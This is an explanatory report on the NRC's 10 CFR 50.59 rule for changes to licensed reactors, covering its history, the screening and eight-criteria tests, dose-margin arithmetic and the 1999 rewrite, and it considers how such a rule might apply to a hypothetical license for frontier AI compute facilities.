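# The NRC's 10 CFR 50.59 change rule, and which data-center changes would need prior approval under a compute license

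## What is 10 CFR 50.59, and why does a license need a rule about changes?

Section 50.59 of title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, usually written 10 CFR 50.59, governs changes to nuclear reactors that already hold an operating license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, enforces it. A reactor's owner may change the plant or its procedures, or run a test, without the NRC's prior approval if doing so does not alter certain limits in the license or meet any of eight listed criteria. Otherwise, the owner must first obtain a license amendment.

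A license needs a rule like this because the regulator approves a facility as its owner described it on one day, and the facility then keeps changing. A worn pump has to be replaced with a different model because the original is no longer made, engineers move a valve to make it easier to reach, or operators rewrite a procedure. If every such change needed government approval, a repair that takes an afternoon could wait months while the worn pump stayed in place, which would hardly make the plant safer. But if none did, hundreds of small, individually sensible changes over twenty years could leave the owner running a plant the regulator never reviewed. Section 50.59 therefore has the owner make the first decision about which changes need approval.

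Part of the case for doing it that way is workload. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, describe how orders for new plants rose sharply in the 1960s, when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed reactors before the NRC existed. The AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, and the average wait for a construction license went from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Those delays were for new plants, but having to review repairs such as pump replacements as well would probably have made them longer.

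### The three parts of a reactor license

The first part is the license and its technical specifications, which are operating limits that the owner cannot change without the regulator's agreement. The AEC first proposed this system in the Federal Register (1961), the government's daily journal of rules and notices, and listed what it expected the specifications to cover at an ordinary water-cooled reactor. The list runs to several columns and includes maximum thermal power, the largest number of fuel elements in the core, the pressure the containment vessel must withstand and how much it may leak, the number of coolant pumps per loop, and the longest acceptable delay before an emergency shutdown takes effect. It also includes the owner's procedures for reviewing proposed modifications, because the AEC did not want the owner to change those procedures without its agreement.

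The second part is the safety analysis report, a much longer document in which the owner describes the plant, what each safety system has to do, and how the plant would behave in a list of analysed accidents. (In 1961 it was called the "hazards summary report".) For the purposes of 50.59, the description covers the hardware, the performance each component must deliver, the calculations that demonstrate this performance, and the procedures operators follow, including the response times the analysis assumes. If the report assumes that an operator closes a certain valve within ten minutes, a new procedure that takes fifteen is a change to the facility's safety basis, even if the equipment stays the same.

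Owners update this report periodically. Between updates, 50.59 treats the report as if it already included the changes the owner has made since the last update, so the owner compares each new proposal with the current plant rather than an outdated description. This is sensible, but it means the baseline changes as the plant does.

The third part is the amendment process, which the owner uses to request any change that 50.59 does not allow. The owner files an application with a safety analysis, and the NRC reviews it. In a letter to reactor licensees about the procedure, the NRC reminded them to send a copy of each application to designated state officials and pointed them to the rules on prior public notice. Members of the public can ask for a hearing. According to the copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile, the NRC can put an amendment into effect while a hearing request is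 still pending if it finds that the amendment involves "no significant hazards consideration", and outsiders cannot petition the Commission to review that finding.

So an owner who concludes that 50.59 allows a change without prior approval avoids a review by the NRC's engineers, public notice, and the chance of a hearing. The owner still keeps a written record and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, by which time the new pump may have been running for nearly two years.

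A 50.59 evaluation determines whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needs to review a change beforehand, not whether the change is safe. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that gave the rule its present wording, explains that the evaluation identifies changes that might affect the basis on which the agency licensed the plant, so that it can confirm their safety before they are made. The agency worried that people were confusing these two questions. An owner can propose a real improvement and still need a license amendment, because the improvement rests on an analysis that the NRC has never seen.

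### Where the rule came from

The rule began as a condition on a single reactor. On 2 November 1960 the AEC issued an order about General Electric's Vallecitos Boiling Water Reactor, and the plant's license, DPR-1, came to include provisions on which changes the company could make by itself. Five months later the AEC proposed to extend much the same text to every licensed reactor. Price (1961), an assistant director in the AEC's licensing division, described this history in a letter to the chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that advised the AEC on reactor safety.

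The AEC published the proposed rule on 8 April 1961. This first version let a reactor's licensee change the facility, change the procedures in the hazards summary report, and conduct tests or experiments, unless the licensee's proposal involved a change in the technical specifications or an "unreviewed safety question". A proposal raised an unreviewed safety question if it might increase the probability of a type of accident analysed in the report, might increase the consequences of such an accident, or "may create a credible probability of a nuclear accident of a different type". The definition made no exception for very small increases.

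The 1961 version was in some ways stricter than today's rule. The licensee had to report each change promptly, whereas now a periodic summary is enough, and the AEC would have placed every report in the public record of the licensing case. A licensee who needed authorization had to file a hazards analysis in three signed originals and nineteen copies. For power and testing reactors, a proposal with significant hazards that the original report neither described nor implied would go to the advisory committee and then to a public hearing.

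Older licenses did not yet identify any technical specifications, so the AEC proposed to treat the entire hazards summary report as technical specifications until the license was amended. The new freedom would have helped those plants very little at first, because almost any change to the plant as the report described it would have counted as a change to a binding limit. Likewise, under any license that failed to separate its binding limits from its general description, the owner would have to ask about everything, unless nothing in the license was treated as a limit.

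The rule took more than a year to go from proposal to adoption. The AEC's staff finished a second draft in late November 1961. The advisory committee received it on 7 December but took no action, partly because it lacked time. On 11 January, Graham (1962) warned the committee's members in a memo, *10 CFR Part 50 -- Technical Specifications and Change Procedures*, that the licensing staff were holding up the rule until the committee commented. The NRC's own history dates the rule to 1962. The AEC very probably issued it with the regulation on technical specifications listed in the contents of the Federal Register (1962) for 9 June.

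Some of the criteria changed in 1968. In 1974 Congress split the AEC, whose duty to promote nuclear power conflicted with its duty to regulate it, and gave the safety work to the new NRC, which took over the reactor rules. By the 1990s the test also covered malfunctions of safety equipment and reductions in the margin of safety. In 1999 the NRC replaced the phrase "unreviewed safety question" with the present eight criteria. The basic arrangement has not changed since 1961. The owner still needs the regulator's approval to change some limits, and must apply a test before changing anything else in the report.

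### The parts of a compute facility

Could the same arrangement work for the data centers that train the most capable AI models? We need a few terms to state the question precisely.

An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU, built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A cluster is a set of accelerators networked so that they can work on one job, and the network fabric is the switches, links and software that connect them. In a large job the accelerators must exchange partial results repeatedly, so a slow fabric leaves them idle while they wait for data. Two halls of accelerators joined only by a slow connection are, for most purposes, two clusters. A fast enough link would make them one cluster without adding any chips.

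In a training run, a cluster adjusts a model's weights, which are its internal numbers, by processing a large body of data. A run can last for months. A frontier training run produces, or further trains, a model at or near the highest capability of its time.

FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to mix up. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and people measure the size of a training run in FLOP. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures hardware speed. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a round figure, about right for data-center chips of the mid-2020s), and they achieve 40% of that speed in practice. The cluster then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a ninety-day run uses roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster half the size reaches the same total in 180 days.

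A license that limits a data center's FLOP/s, the rate at which its equipment can compute, does not limit the total FLOP used in a run unless it also limits how long the run can last. A developer can therefore start a much larger run without changing the facility.

The split in the units often follows a split between companies. In a common arrangement, a cloud company owns or leases the building, supplies power and cooling, installs and replaces the accelerators, runs the network fabric and controls physical access. An AI developer rents the cluster, and its staff write the training code, choose the data, start, monitor and stop the run, test the model and decide whether to release it. Some duties don't clearly belong to either company. For example, the developer owns the finished weights, but they may be stored on the cloud company's disks, and the contract settles who is responsible for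 which parts of their security. The cloud company can generally see how many accelerators its customer is using and how much power they draw, but it may know little about what the customer is training.

A reactor has nothing quite like this. There, one licensee answers for the pump, the procedure and the analysis that links them. At a rented cluster the cloud company could replace every chip without knowing what the next job will be, and the developer could begin an entirely new kind of job without anyone touching a cable. (Some developers run their own data centers, and then the problem shrinks to one of coordination inside a company.)

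### No US law appears to license compute

As of October 2026, no US law appears to require a license for a compute facility because of what it computes. Data centers do need permits from state and local authorities, which control where they can be built, and on-site generators may need further approvals. Mondaq's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* notes that even a bill to exempt off-grid power systems from federal utility regulation would leave those state and local requirements in place. But these permits cover land and electricity, and don't include a safety description of the cluster that a regulator could use to judge later changes.

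The federal proposals of 2026 don't fill the gap either. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Mark Warner, would withdraw a tax break from AI data centers and require operators to report their electricity and water use. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, is closer in motive, since it would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI, but a halt on construction is very different from a license with conditions on operation. Other House bills deal with electricity rates and environmental studies, and the pending ones had gained no traction when the news outlet E&E News published *Trump AI directive could spur congressional action on data centers*. President Trump, by contrast,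 proposed a federal framework in March with looser permitting for data centers, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Trump's AI Framework Would Ease Data Center Permitting* (2026).

A compute license in the reactor sense is therefore hypothetical, and no published proposal appears to carry 50.59 over to data centers. Still, one can suppose that a frontier facility held such a license and ask which changes its operator could make without prior approval. Four of them cover most of the ground:

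- replacing the installed accelerators with a newer model
- expanding the cluster with more accelerators
- putting in a new network fabric while keeping the same chips
- starting a new frontier training run on equipment that nobody has changed

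## How does a reactor owner decide whether a change needs approval?

Before the owner's engineers turn to 50.59, they must be satisfied that the change is safe and will work. They then ask four questions, in order. Does a more specific rule govern the change? Does the change alter the technical specifications? Does it affect a safety function at all? If so, does it meet any of the eight criteria?

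Most of the practical guidance on answering these questions comes from NEI 96-07, a manual written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association. The NRC endorsed the November 2000 version in its *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2000), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.187. The examples and likelihood figures below come from the final draft that NEI sent the NRC in February 2000, *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000). An owner may use other methods if the NRC accepts them. The NRC warned owners to check that an example from the manual fits their plant before relying on it.

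### Changes that 50.59 does not cover

Section 50.59 doesn't apply to changes for which another regulation already sets criteria, so the owner removes these first. The emergency plan, the security plan and the quality assurance program each have their own paragraph in section 50.54, and the methods for calculating a loss-of-coolant accident fall under section 50.46. At plants whose license includes the NRC's standard fire protection condition, the owner may change the fire protection program without approval as long as the plant can still shut down safely, and stay shut down, in a fire. If a new fire wall also blocks the airflow to a safety pump, the owner still has to review the effect on airflow under 50.59.

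Maintenance also has a separate rule, which requires the owner to assess the risk of taking equipment out of service. In *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a chapter of its manual for inspectors, the NRC suggests identifying maintenance by whether the plant returns to the same configuration afterwards. Replacing a worn pump with an identical one is therefore maintenance, but installing a different model is a design change, so the owner has to go on to the next question. Scaffolding or lead shielding that supports a repair also counts as maintenance, unless the owner expects it to stay for more than 90 days with the reactor at power. In that case the owner has to apply 50.59 before putting it up.

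Changes to how the owner runs its organization mostly fall outside the rule. NEI leaves shift staffing, staff qualifications, training programs and the procedure for modifying the plant to the quality assurance program. In 1961 the AEC wanted to include the modification procedure in the binding limits. That idea partly survives, since most technical specifications require an on-site group to review proposed modifications.

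The owner next checks whether the change requires an amendment to the technical specifications. If it does, the owner applies for one and doesn't have to answer the eight criteria, because the NRC has to approve the change whatever the answers are. NEI describes a project that adds components, rearranges a good deal of piping, and changes the setpoints at which the reactor's protection system acts. The setpoints are in the technical specifications, so the owner needs an amendment to change them. The owner applies 50.59 to the rest of the project, including any new demands on the operators.

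### Screening: does the change affect a safety function?

The Code of Federal Regulations defines a change as an alteration, addition or removal in the plant or its procedures that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant will perform it. An engineer who revises the calculation showing that a cooling system will work has therefore made a change, even if nobody touches the plant. If a proposal affects no such function, method or evaluation, it "screens out" and the owner can go ahead.

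NEI and the NRC read "affects" in the rule as "adversely affects", which is narrower. They reason that a purely beneficial change can't make an accident more likely or worse, so the eight criteria could not apply to it. A change is adverse if it reduces the capability, performance, qualification or reliability of the equipment, or if it takes the plant outside the range that the safety analysis report covers. If the engineers can't rule out an adverse effect, they have to do the full evaluation.

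Two changes to the same valve show the difference between a change that screens out and one that screens in. At some reactors, operators leave open a valve between an emergency water tank and the cooling system, so that water flows in without further action if the reactor loses pressure. In NEI's example, the owner wants to fit a different actuator, the device that moves the valve. This change screens out if the engineers confirm that the new actuator can do the old one's job and won't harm the electrical supply. If the owner instead wants to keep the valve closed and have it open automatically when pressure falls, the change screens in. The emergency water would then depend on the valve moving at the right moment, which makes the function less reliable.

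A staffing decision can have the same effect if the safety analysis depends on it. NEI describes a plant that moves from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, so operators make their mid-shift rounds every six hours instead of every four. The safety analysis report assumes that an operator on rounds would find a certain pipe break within four hours, so the new shift pattern screens in. But if the report names the shift supervisor as the person who authorizes releases of radioactive liquid, the owner can reassign that job without an evaluation, because no safety analysis depends on who authorizes the releases.

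Indirect effects are harder to spot. Extra heat from ordinary equipment can overload a cooling system it shares with safety equipment, and the ordinary equipment may not appear in the safety analysis report. The NRC cautions that an engineer who screens a change only by searching the report for keywords might miss such effects.

The rule also covers tests and experiments that the report does not describe. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, these include any activity in which the owner uses or controls equipment outside the "reference bounds of the design bases", or in a way inconsistent with the report's analyses or descriptions. (The design bases are the functions each component must perform and the ranges of values its designers chose.) An owner can therefore need an evaluation just for using existing equipment in a new way. NEI's examples are injecting hydrogen into a reactor's coolant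 to slow the cracking of metal parts, and operating with experimental fuel assemblies. Taking measurements that don't interfere with the equipment doesn't require an evaluation.

Sometimes the plant differs from the report by accident, perhaps because a contractor made a mistake years earlier. If the owner decides to keep the plant as it is, the NRC expects the owner to review the difference under 50.59 as if proposing the change now.

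In an NEI example that ends at screening, the owner wants to change the bolts that hold a rupture disk, a thin plate designed to burst and relieve pressure. The new bolts are made of a different material and have fewer threads, so they aren't identical replacements and the change isn't maintenance. Nothing in the example affects the technical specifications. The new bolts have equivalent strength and load capacity, and the disk will still perform its design function of bursting at a certain pressure, which stays the same. The change therefore screens out as an equivalent replacement. The owner files the reasoning with the job's records, corrects the safety analysis report if it describes the old bolts, and installs the new ones. It doesn't have to answer the eight criteria or mention the bolts in its periodic report to the NRC.

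### The eight criteria

If a change screens in, the owner writes an evaluation of it against the eight criteria in paragraph (c)(2). In plain words, the owner needs a license amendment if the change would do any of the following:

- Likelihood (i and ii): cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety analysis report already evaluates, or in the likelihood of a malfunction of equipment important to safety.
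- Consequences (iii and iv): cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or such a malfunction.
- New events (v and vi): create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any in the report, or of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report.
- Barrier limits (vii): exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold radioactive material in.
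- Methods (viii): depart from a method of evaluation in the report that supports the design bases or the safety analyses.

A change needs prior NRC approval if it meets any one of the criteria. The owner can't offset a higher chance of an accident with milder consequences. The owner also can't combine a harmful change with an unrelated helpful one and evaluate the net effect. The NRC forbids this because the helpful change might otherwise keep the agency from reviewing the harmful one.

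### How much is "more than minimal"?

Four of the criteria depend on the phrase "more than a minimal increase", which the NRC introduced in 1999. For the frequency of accidents, NEI starts from broad categories that engineers used when the plants first got their licenses: events to expect about once a year, events to expect about once in a plant's life, and events that no one expects but that could release a lot of radioactive material. A change that moves an accident into a more frequent category is clearly more than minimal. Within a category the owner normally relies on engineering judgement. If the owner does calculate a frequency, the increase is minimal if it is no more than 10% of the frequency before the change, or if the new frequency stays below one in a million. (The draft prints the second figure without a unit, presumably meaning per year.)

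Because either condition is enough, the second gives the owner a lot of freedom to make changes that affect very rare accidents. If an accident has a frequency of one in a hundred million, a change could make it ninety times more frequent and still pass.

For malfunctions, NEI sets the limit at a factor of two. An owner applies it at the level of the change, so a change to a component may double that component's chance of failing. But if the whole emergency power system became twice as likely to fail, the frequency of a total loss of power at the plant would probably rise by more than 10%, and the owner would need an amendment under the accident criterion. Reducing redundancy or separation between safety systems also counts as more than minimal, regardless of the calculated effect.

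The NRC's inspection manual gives no numbers for likelihood and refers the reader to NEI 96-07 for specifics. It says the malfunction criterion requires an amendment only if there is some reason to conclude that the likelihood of a malfunction has increased. The owner doesn't have to prove that it couldn't have increased. At the screening stage, however, an owner who can't rule out an adverse effect must go on to the evaluation. Doubt alone therefore requires a written evaluation but usually not NRC approval.

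### The dose rule and how small changes add up

The rule is more exact about consequences, meaning the radiation dose to the public or to control room staff that the owner calculates for each accident. NEI and the NRC both set the increase allowed without approval at 10% of the remaining margin, which is the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. If *D* is the current dose and *L* the limit, a single change may add at most 0.1 × (*L* − *D*).

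The second condition is that the new dose must not exceed the guideline for that accident in the Standard Review Plan, the handbook that NRC reviewers use. For accidents that are more likely than the worst ones, the guideline can be far below the legal limit. However, increases of around 0.1 rem (a unit of radiation dose) need no approval, even if the change doesn't meet the other conditions.

One of NEI's examples is a proposed change to control-room ventilation. In the existing analysis, operators would receive 4 rem after a loss-of-coolant accident, against a limit of 5 rem. With the change, they would receive 4.5 rem. That is still within the limit, but a change may increase the dose by no more than a tenth of the remaining margin, which here is 0.1 rem. This change would add 0.5 rem, so the owner needs a license amendment.

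A plant with more margin has more freedom. Suppose the calculated dose for some accident is 5 rem, the limit is 25, and the Standard Review Plan has no lower figure. The margin is 20 rem, so a change may add 2. Once the owner has made it, the new baseline is 7 rem and the margin is 18, which allows the next change to add 1.8. If the owner keeps using the full allowance, the dose after *n* changes is

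25 − 20 × 0.9ⁿ rem.

After seven changes the dose is about 15.4 rem, and more than half of the original margin is gone. After twenty it is about 22.6 rem. None of the twenty changes would have needed approval under the dose rule, although a single change with the same total effect would have.

An owner could also gain by splitting up a large modification. Raising the dose from 5 rem to 8.8 in one change needs an amendment, but reaching 8.8 through two unrelated changes of 2 and 1.8 rem does not. The guidance partly addresses this by having the owner evaluate interdependent changes together, such as a pump upgrade and the extra cooling water the new pump needs. But the formula does not add up the increases from separate changes.

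The 10% rule alone can never let this drift take the dose past the legal limit, because each allowance is a fraction of the remaining margin. The Standard Review Plan guideline often stops the owner much sooner. In NEI's example of a steam generator tube rupture, the calculated thyroid dose is 25 rem, the guideline is 30 and the legal limit is 300. A change that raises the dose to 29 rem is acceptable because the increase of 4 rem is less than a tenth of the margin to the legal limit, which is 27.5 rem, and the dose stays under the guideline. The 10% rule would then allow another 27.1 rem, but the guideline leaves room for only 1.

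The exception for very small increases slightly weakens the first of these limits. Once less than 1 rem of margin remains, a tenth of that margin is less than 0.1 rem, so the owner can use the exception instead. In one of NEI's examples, the calculated dose is 77 rem, already above the 75 rem guideline, and an increase to 77.1 rem still counts as minimal. The legal limits continue to apply.

Allowed increases in likelihood compound instead of tapering, so eight successive increases of 10% more than double the frequency of an accident. Engineering rules are the main limit on these increases. The plant must still meet the NRC's general design criteria and the industry codes that the owner has committed to, and NEI treats a departure from the design criteria as more than minimal by definition.

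### New accidents, barrier limits and new methods

The criterion on accidents of a different type has no "minimal" allowance, but it covers only accidents about as likely as those in the safety analysis report, so one that needs several independent failures at once doesn't count. A new cause of an accident that the report already covers doesn't count either. The NRC saw a need to clarify this point in 2019, and a draft of the next revision of its regulatory guide, *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests and Experiments"* (2020), explains that an accident of a different type requires a different accident analysis, not just a revision of an existing one.

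The malfunction criterion depends on the result of a failure, not its cause. Suppose the owner replaces the analog controls on the pumps that feed water to the steam generators with digital ones. The digital system can fail in ways the old one couldn't. But if every failure still leaves the water flow at maximum, at minimum or unchanged, and the report already covers those outcomes, the result is not different. NEI warns about upgrades that connect previously independent systems. If one fault could now disable both, an analysis that considered them one at a time may no longer cover the outcome, and the owner has to look further. A physical modification can also cause a failure the report never considered. For example, an open vent line at the outlet of an emergency cooling pump might let gas into the pipes and keep the system from working properly.

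The next criterion covers the design limits of an operating reactor's three barriers: the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the cooling system, and the containment building. One such limit is the pressure the containment can withstand. A change needs approval if it would exceed or alter a limit. The NRC does not apply a "minimal increase" standard here or consider what share of the remaining margin the change uses. Suppose the containment limit is 50 pounds per square inch and the calculated peak pressure is 45. A modification that raises the peak to 49 does not need approval under this criterion, though it may under another. A modification that raises it to 51 does, and so does a proposal to redefine the limit as 55.

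The last criterion covers changes to calculation methods. For the same containment, with a calculated peak of 45 pounds per square inch and a limit of 50, NEI classes a revised method that predicts 48 as conservative, so the owner may adopt it without approval. If the revised method predicts 40, adopting it counts as a departure from the old method and requires an amendment. The building is the same in both cases, but the lower prediction would double the room for later changes, from 5 pounds per square inch to 10. Without this criterion, an owner who had raised a calculated dose from 5 rem to 7 could switch to a method that gives lower results, bring the figure back to 5, and start using up the margin again.

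There are two exceptions. The owner may revise part of a method if the results are "essentially the same", meaning within the margin of error for that kind of analysis. It may also switch to a method the NRC has already approved for the same purpose, but it must use the whole method and follow the conditions of the approval.

The owner treats the physical values that go into a calculation, such as temperatures and flow rates, as part of the plant, and judges changes to them by the other seven criteria. But the same value can be an input in one analysis and part of the method in another. NEI describes two analyses that both assume the reactor is running at 105% of its normal power. In the first, a steam-pipe analysis, the owner used the higher figure to leave room for a future power increase. If the owner drops that plan and reruns the analysis at 100%, it has only changed an input. In the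 second, a loss-of-coolant analysis, some of the other assumptions were too optimistic, and the NRC accepted the analysis only because the higher power made up for them. The extra 5% is therefore part of the method, and the owner has to evaluate its removal under the methods criterion. To tell the two cases apart, the engineer has to know why the NRC accepted the original analysis. The safety analysis report may not give the reason, and the NRC notes that a good evaluation often also requires the agency's past safety evaluations and correspondence.

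### Records and reports

The owner has to keep a written evaluation of every change that screens in and goes ahead without approval, explaining why the change didn't need it. The NRC does not accept a checklist. The evaluation of a minor change can be short, but a qualified reviewer should be able to follow the reasoning without asking the person who wrote it. The evaluation should also identify the documents the engineer consulted and any assumptions or judgements behind the result.

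The owner keeps records of changes to the facility until the license ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years. Every 24 months, the owner also sends the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarizes each evaluation. For some new plants, the report is due every six months from the license application until the NRC finds that the plant is ready to operate. These duties continue after a reactor shuts down permanently, because 50.59 still applies to its owner.

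Changes that screen out don't appear in the owner's report to the NRC, so an inspector has to check those decisions in the files on site. The rule doesn't require the owner to document the screening, although the NRC expects records of it under the quality assurance program. The agency therefore receives the least information about screening, the step where a mistake could matter most, because an owner who wrongly screens out a change never applies the eight criteria to it.

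### What an amendment involves

If the change meets any criterion, the owner must apply for a license amendment under section 50.90 and can't make the change until the NRC approves it. For the control-room ventilation, the owner would send the NRC the new design and the analysis behind the 4.5 rem figure. The agency would judge them by the same considerations it uses for an original license, as far as those apply.

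The owner also gives its view on whether the amendment involves a "significant hazards consideration". Under the long-standing wording of section 50.92, it does not if it would not significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident already evaluated, create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. Under section 50.91, the NRC normally publishes its proposed answer and gives the public 30 days to comment, with shorter procedures for urgent cases. These tests resemble the criteria in 50.59, but the threshold is higher. An increase from 4 to 4.5 rem is more than minimal, but the owner could reasonably argue that it isn't significant because the dose stays within the limit. If the NRC agreed, it could issue the amendment without waiting for the outcome of a hearing.

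The review usually takes much longer than the owner's evaluation. Amendments usually have a 12-month schedule, according to the National Law Review's (2026) summary of the NRC's new hearing rule. The agency published the rule on 3 November 2026, and it applies to contested proceedings that the NRC announces from 3 December. The rule has three tracks. The "standard" track is for the most complex applications, such as a license for a new reactor whose design the NRC has not already approved. Most amendments go on the "focused" track. The "expedited" track is for simple cases, including certain small power increases and amendments that adopt technical specification changes the NRC has already approved in general form.

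The NRC expects to finish standard and focused proceedings within about 11 to 13.5 months, and expedited ones in under six. Its March proposal (NRC, 2026) had a general target of 8 to 14 months. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) gives limits of 18, 12 and 6 months for the hearings themselves, but the 18- and 12-month figures probably come from the application review schedules in the law-firm summary, which they match.

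Under the new rule, a hearing starts as soon as practicable after the presiding officer accepts a challenger's objection. Previously, it started only after the NRC's staff had finished their technical review. The agency's general counsel, Matt Pociask, told reporters that a hearing would now finish no later than the staff's review, according to The Vanguard USA. If the hearing and review periods start together, an amendment on a 12-month schedule would require a hearing near the lower end of the agency's estimate. A hearing happens only if someone requests one and raises an admissible objection, so for most owners the delay to plan for is the staff's review, which takes about a year.

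That is long enough to influence what owners propose. NEI complained in 2000 that some owners had withdrawn beneficial changes after finding that the changes would need an amendment. The owner of the control room could instead redesign the ventilation so that the calculated dose rises to no more than 4.1 rem. If the new design meets none of the other criteria, the owner can install it without asking the NRC.

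## Why was the threshold rewritten in 1999, and what would the 2026 proposal change?

The tenth of a rem that the control-room owner may add without asking is an allowance the NRC created in 1999. The earlier rule had nothing like it. An owner needed approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question", and a change did so in any of these cases:

- The probability or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction that the safety analysis report already evaluated "may be increased".
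- The change might create the possibility of an accident or malfunction of a different type.
- The change would reduce the margin of safety "as defined in the basis for any technical specification".

Almost any change to a plant affects the probability of some accident or malfunction. Suppose the owner replaces a valve with a different model, and the estimates of how often each one sticks overlap so much that nobody can tell which is better. The new valve may be slightly worse, so someone who read "may be increased" literally would send this replacement to the NRC, along with most later ones. The "margin of safety" criterion was also hard to apply because no regulation defined the term, as the NRC acknowledged in its October 1998 proposed rule.

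The industry read the words more loosely. In the 1997 edition of NEI 96-07, NEI advised owners not to count a change in probability as an increase if it was so small, or the estimates so uncertain, that an engineer couldn't reasonably conclude that the probability had changed. On that reading, the valve needs no approval. This policy is sensible, but it's hard to derive from a rule that requires approval when the probability "may" increase.

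The NRC and the nuclear industry had disagreed about the rule for years. In 1989 the industry published NSAC-125, the manual that preceded NEI 96-07. The NRC's staff thought its process was generally sound but found that it departed from the rule's wording in places, so the agency neither endorsed nor rejected it. Plant owners used it anyway, and the different readings of the rule contributed to disputes over inspection findings and penalties.

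The NRC began to reassess the change process in 1995, around the time the Millstone plant in Connecticut was drawing attention to changes owners made on their own authority. In February 1997, NRC staff sent the commissioners a paper, SECY-97-035, which proposed positions on the disputed points and included a comparison with NSAC-125. Some positions confirmed existing NRC practice, and others covered questions on which the agency had never given guidance. The NRC published the paper for comment that May as draft NUREG-1606, and many commenters strongly opposed it.

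NEI sent the NRC its own revised manual in October, along with an initiative for the whole industry to adopt it by June 1998. The NRC replied in January that parts of the manual were unacceptable under the rule as written. By then the agency had concluded that better guidance would settle only some of the disagreements and that it had to change the rule to settle the rest.

### How the NRC chose "more than a minimal increase"

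In its 1998 proposal, the NRC said that too strict a threshold would make owners and NRC staff spend their time on changes that made no difference. It said safety margins could shrink without review if the threshold was too loose, especially through the combined effect of several changes.

The NRC proposed to replace "may be increased" with "would result in more than a minimal increase". "More than minimal" allowed the owner a minimal increase without an amendment. "Would" reduced what the owner had to show, since the mere possibility of an increase no longer required an amendment. The NRC also changed "may be created" to "would create" in the criterion on new types of accident, so that an owner wouldn't have to prove that none was possible.

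The NRC gave its reason for accepting small increases in the October 1999 notice that amended the Code of Federal Regulations. When it first licensed the plants, its reviewers sorted accidents into broad frequency classes. They also assumed that equipment would fail, to see how well the design coped, usually without estimating how likely the failure was. Because the original decision never depended on a precise number, a small change within a class couldn't undermine it.

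This is a good argument for any one change, but it does little to justify the twentieth in a series. Only the dose allowance shrinks as the owner uses it up.

Sixty organizations and individuals commented on the proposal, including 35 utilities with power reactors. Forty commenters endorsed NEI's comments. A few thought the NRC should leave the rule alone and accept NEI 96-07. The agency had offered three definitions of a "minimal" dose increase, and most commenters preferred 10% of the remaining margin. One suggested 20%, and others wanted to allow increases up to the regulatory limit.

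The NRC rejected that last idea because the rule is meant to let the agency check the owner's review before certain changes go ahead. An owner who could go up to the limit might use all the margin in one step, and the NRC would find out afterwards. The agency also wanted "minimal" to stay well below "significant", the threshold it uses for hearings.

Some commenters asked for numbers on likelihood too, but the NRC gave none in the 1999 notice. It changed "probability" to "likelihood" in the malfunction criterion to make clear that it didn't expect a calculation. The 10% and factor-of-two figures came from NEI's manual the following year.

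The NRC replaced the undefined "margin of safety" with the present criteria on barrier limits and methods of evaluation. SECY-97-035 had already given part of the reasoning for the methods criterion. Suppose a modification adds 1 rem to a calculated dose of 5 rem, but the owner also switches to a new method that lowers the result by 1.2 rem. The new result is 4.8 rem, so the modification looks like an improvement even though it raised the dose. The staff concluded that an owner could judge a change only by applying the same valid method to the plant before and after it. The Commission agreed that methods needed a tight rule, and it left owners "only a small degree of flexibility" where a new method gives less cautious results.

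Owners also wanted to know when a change counts as made. A large modification can take months or years to install, and they asked to start work while the NRC was still reviewing the amendment. The NRC agreed, provided that the installation and testing don't violate the technical specifications or need approval themselves, and that the owner doesn't put the modification into use until the NRC approves it. If the NRC refuses, the owner has to revise the modification or leave it unused. For a project that takes a year to build, the year-long review may add little delay, though the owner risks money by starting early.

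The NRC set the new version of 50.59 to take effect 90 days after its supporting guidance. That guidance came out in November 2000, so plant owners worked under the old test until early 2001.

### Why the NRC didn't accept risk calculations

Commenters who wanted numbers had a source in mind. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a way of estimating how often accidents will happen by combining the frequencies of the events that start them with the chances that the plant's defenses fail. The usual result is a core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's fuel. In simplified form,

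CDF = Σ *fᵢ* × *pᵢ*

where *fᵢ* is how often starting event *i* happens in a year, and *pᵢ* is the probability that it leads to core damage.

In an invented example, a plant loses outside electricity once in 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. Both emergency generators fail in one of every thousand such losses, and in a tenth of those cases the crew then fails to restore power in time. This chain of events contributes 0.04 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, to the plant's CDF. If all other chains add up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, the CDF is 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one accident in 50,000 years of operation. A second result, the large early release frequency (LERF), counts only accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can leave.

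The NRC already had a guide to using such results, Regulatory Guide 1.174, and commenters suggested borrowing its values to define "minimal". The Commission refused, mainly for two reasons. One was that the agency had written the guide for changes its own staff would review and approve. A reviewer considers the calculated risk along with other factors, but an owner using the guide's values under 50.59 might decide based on that number alone, with no reviewer involved.

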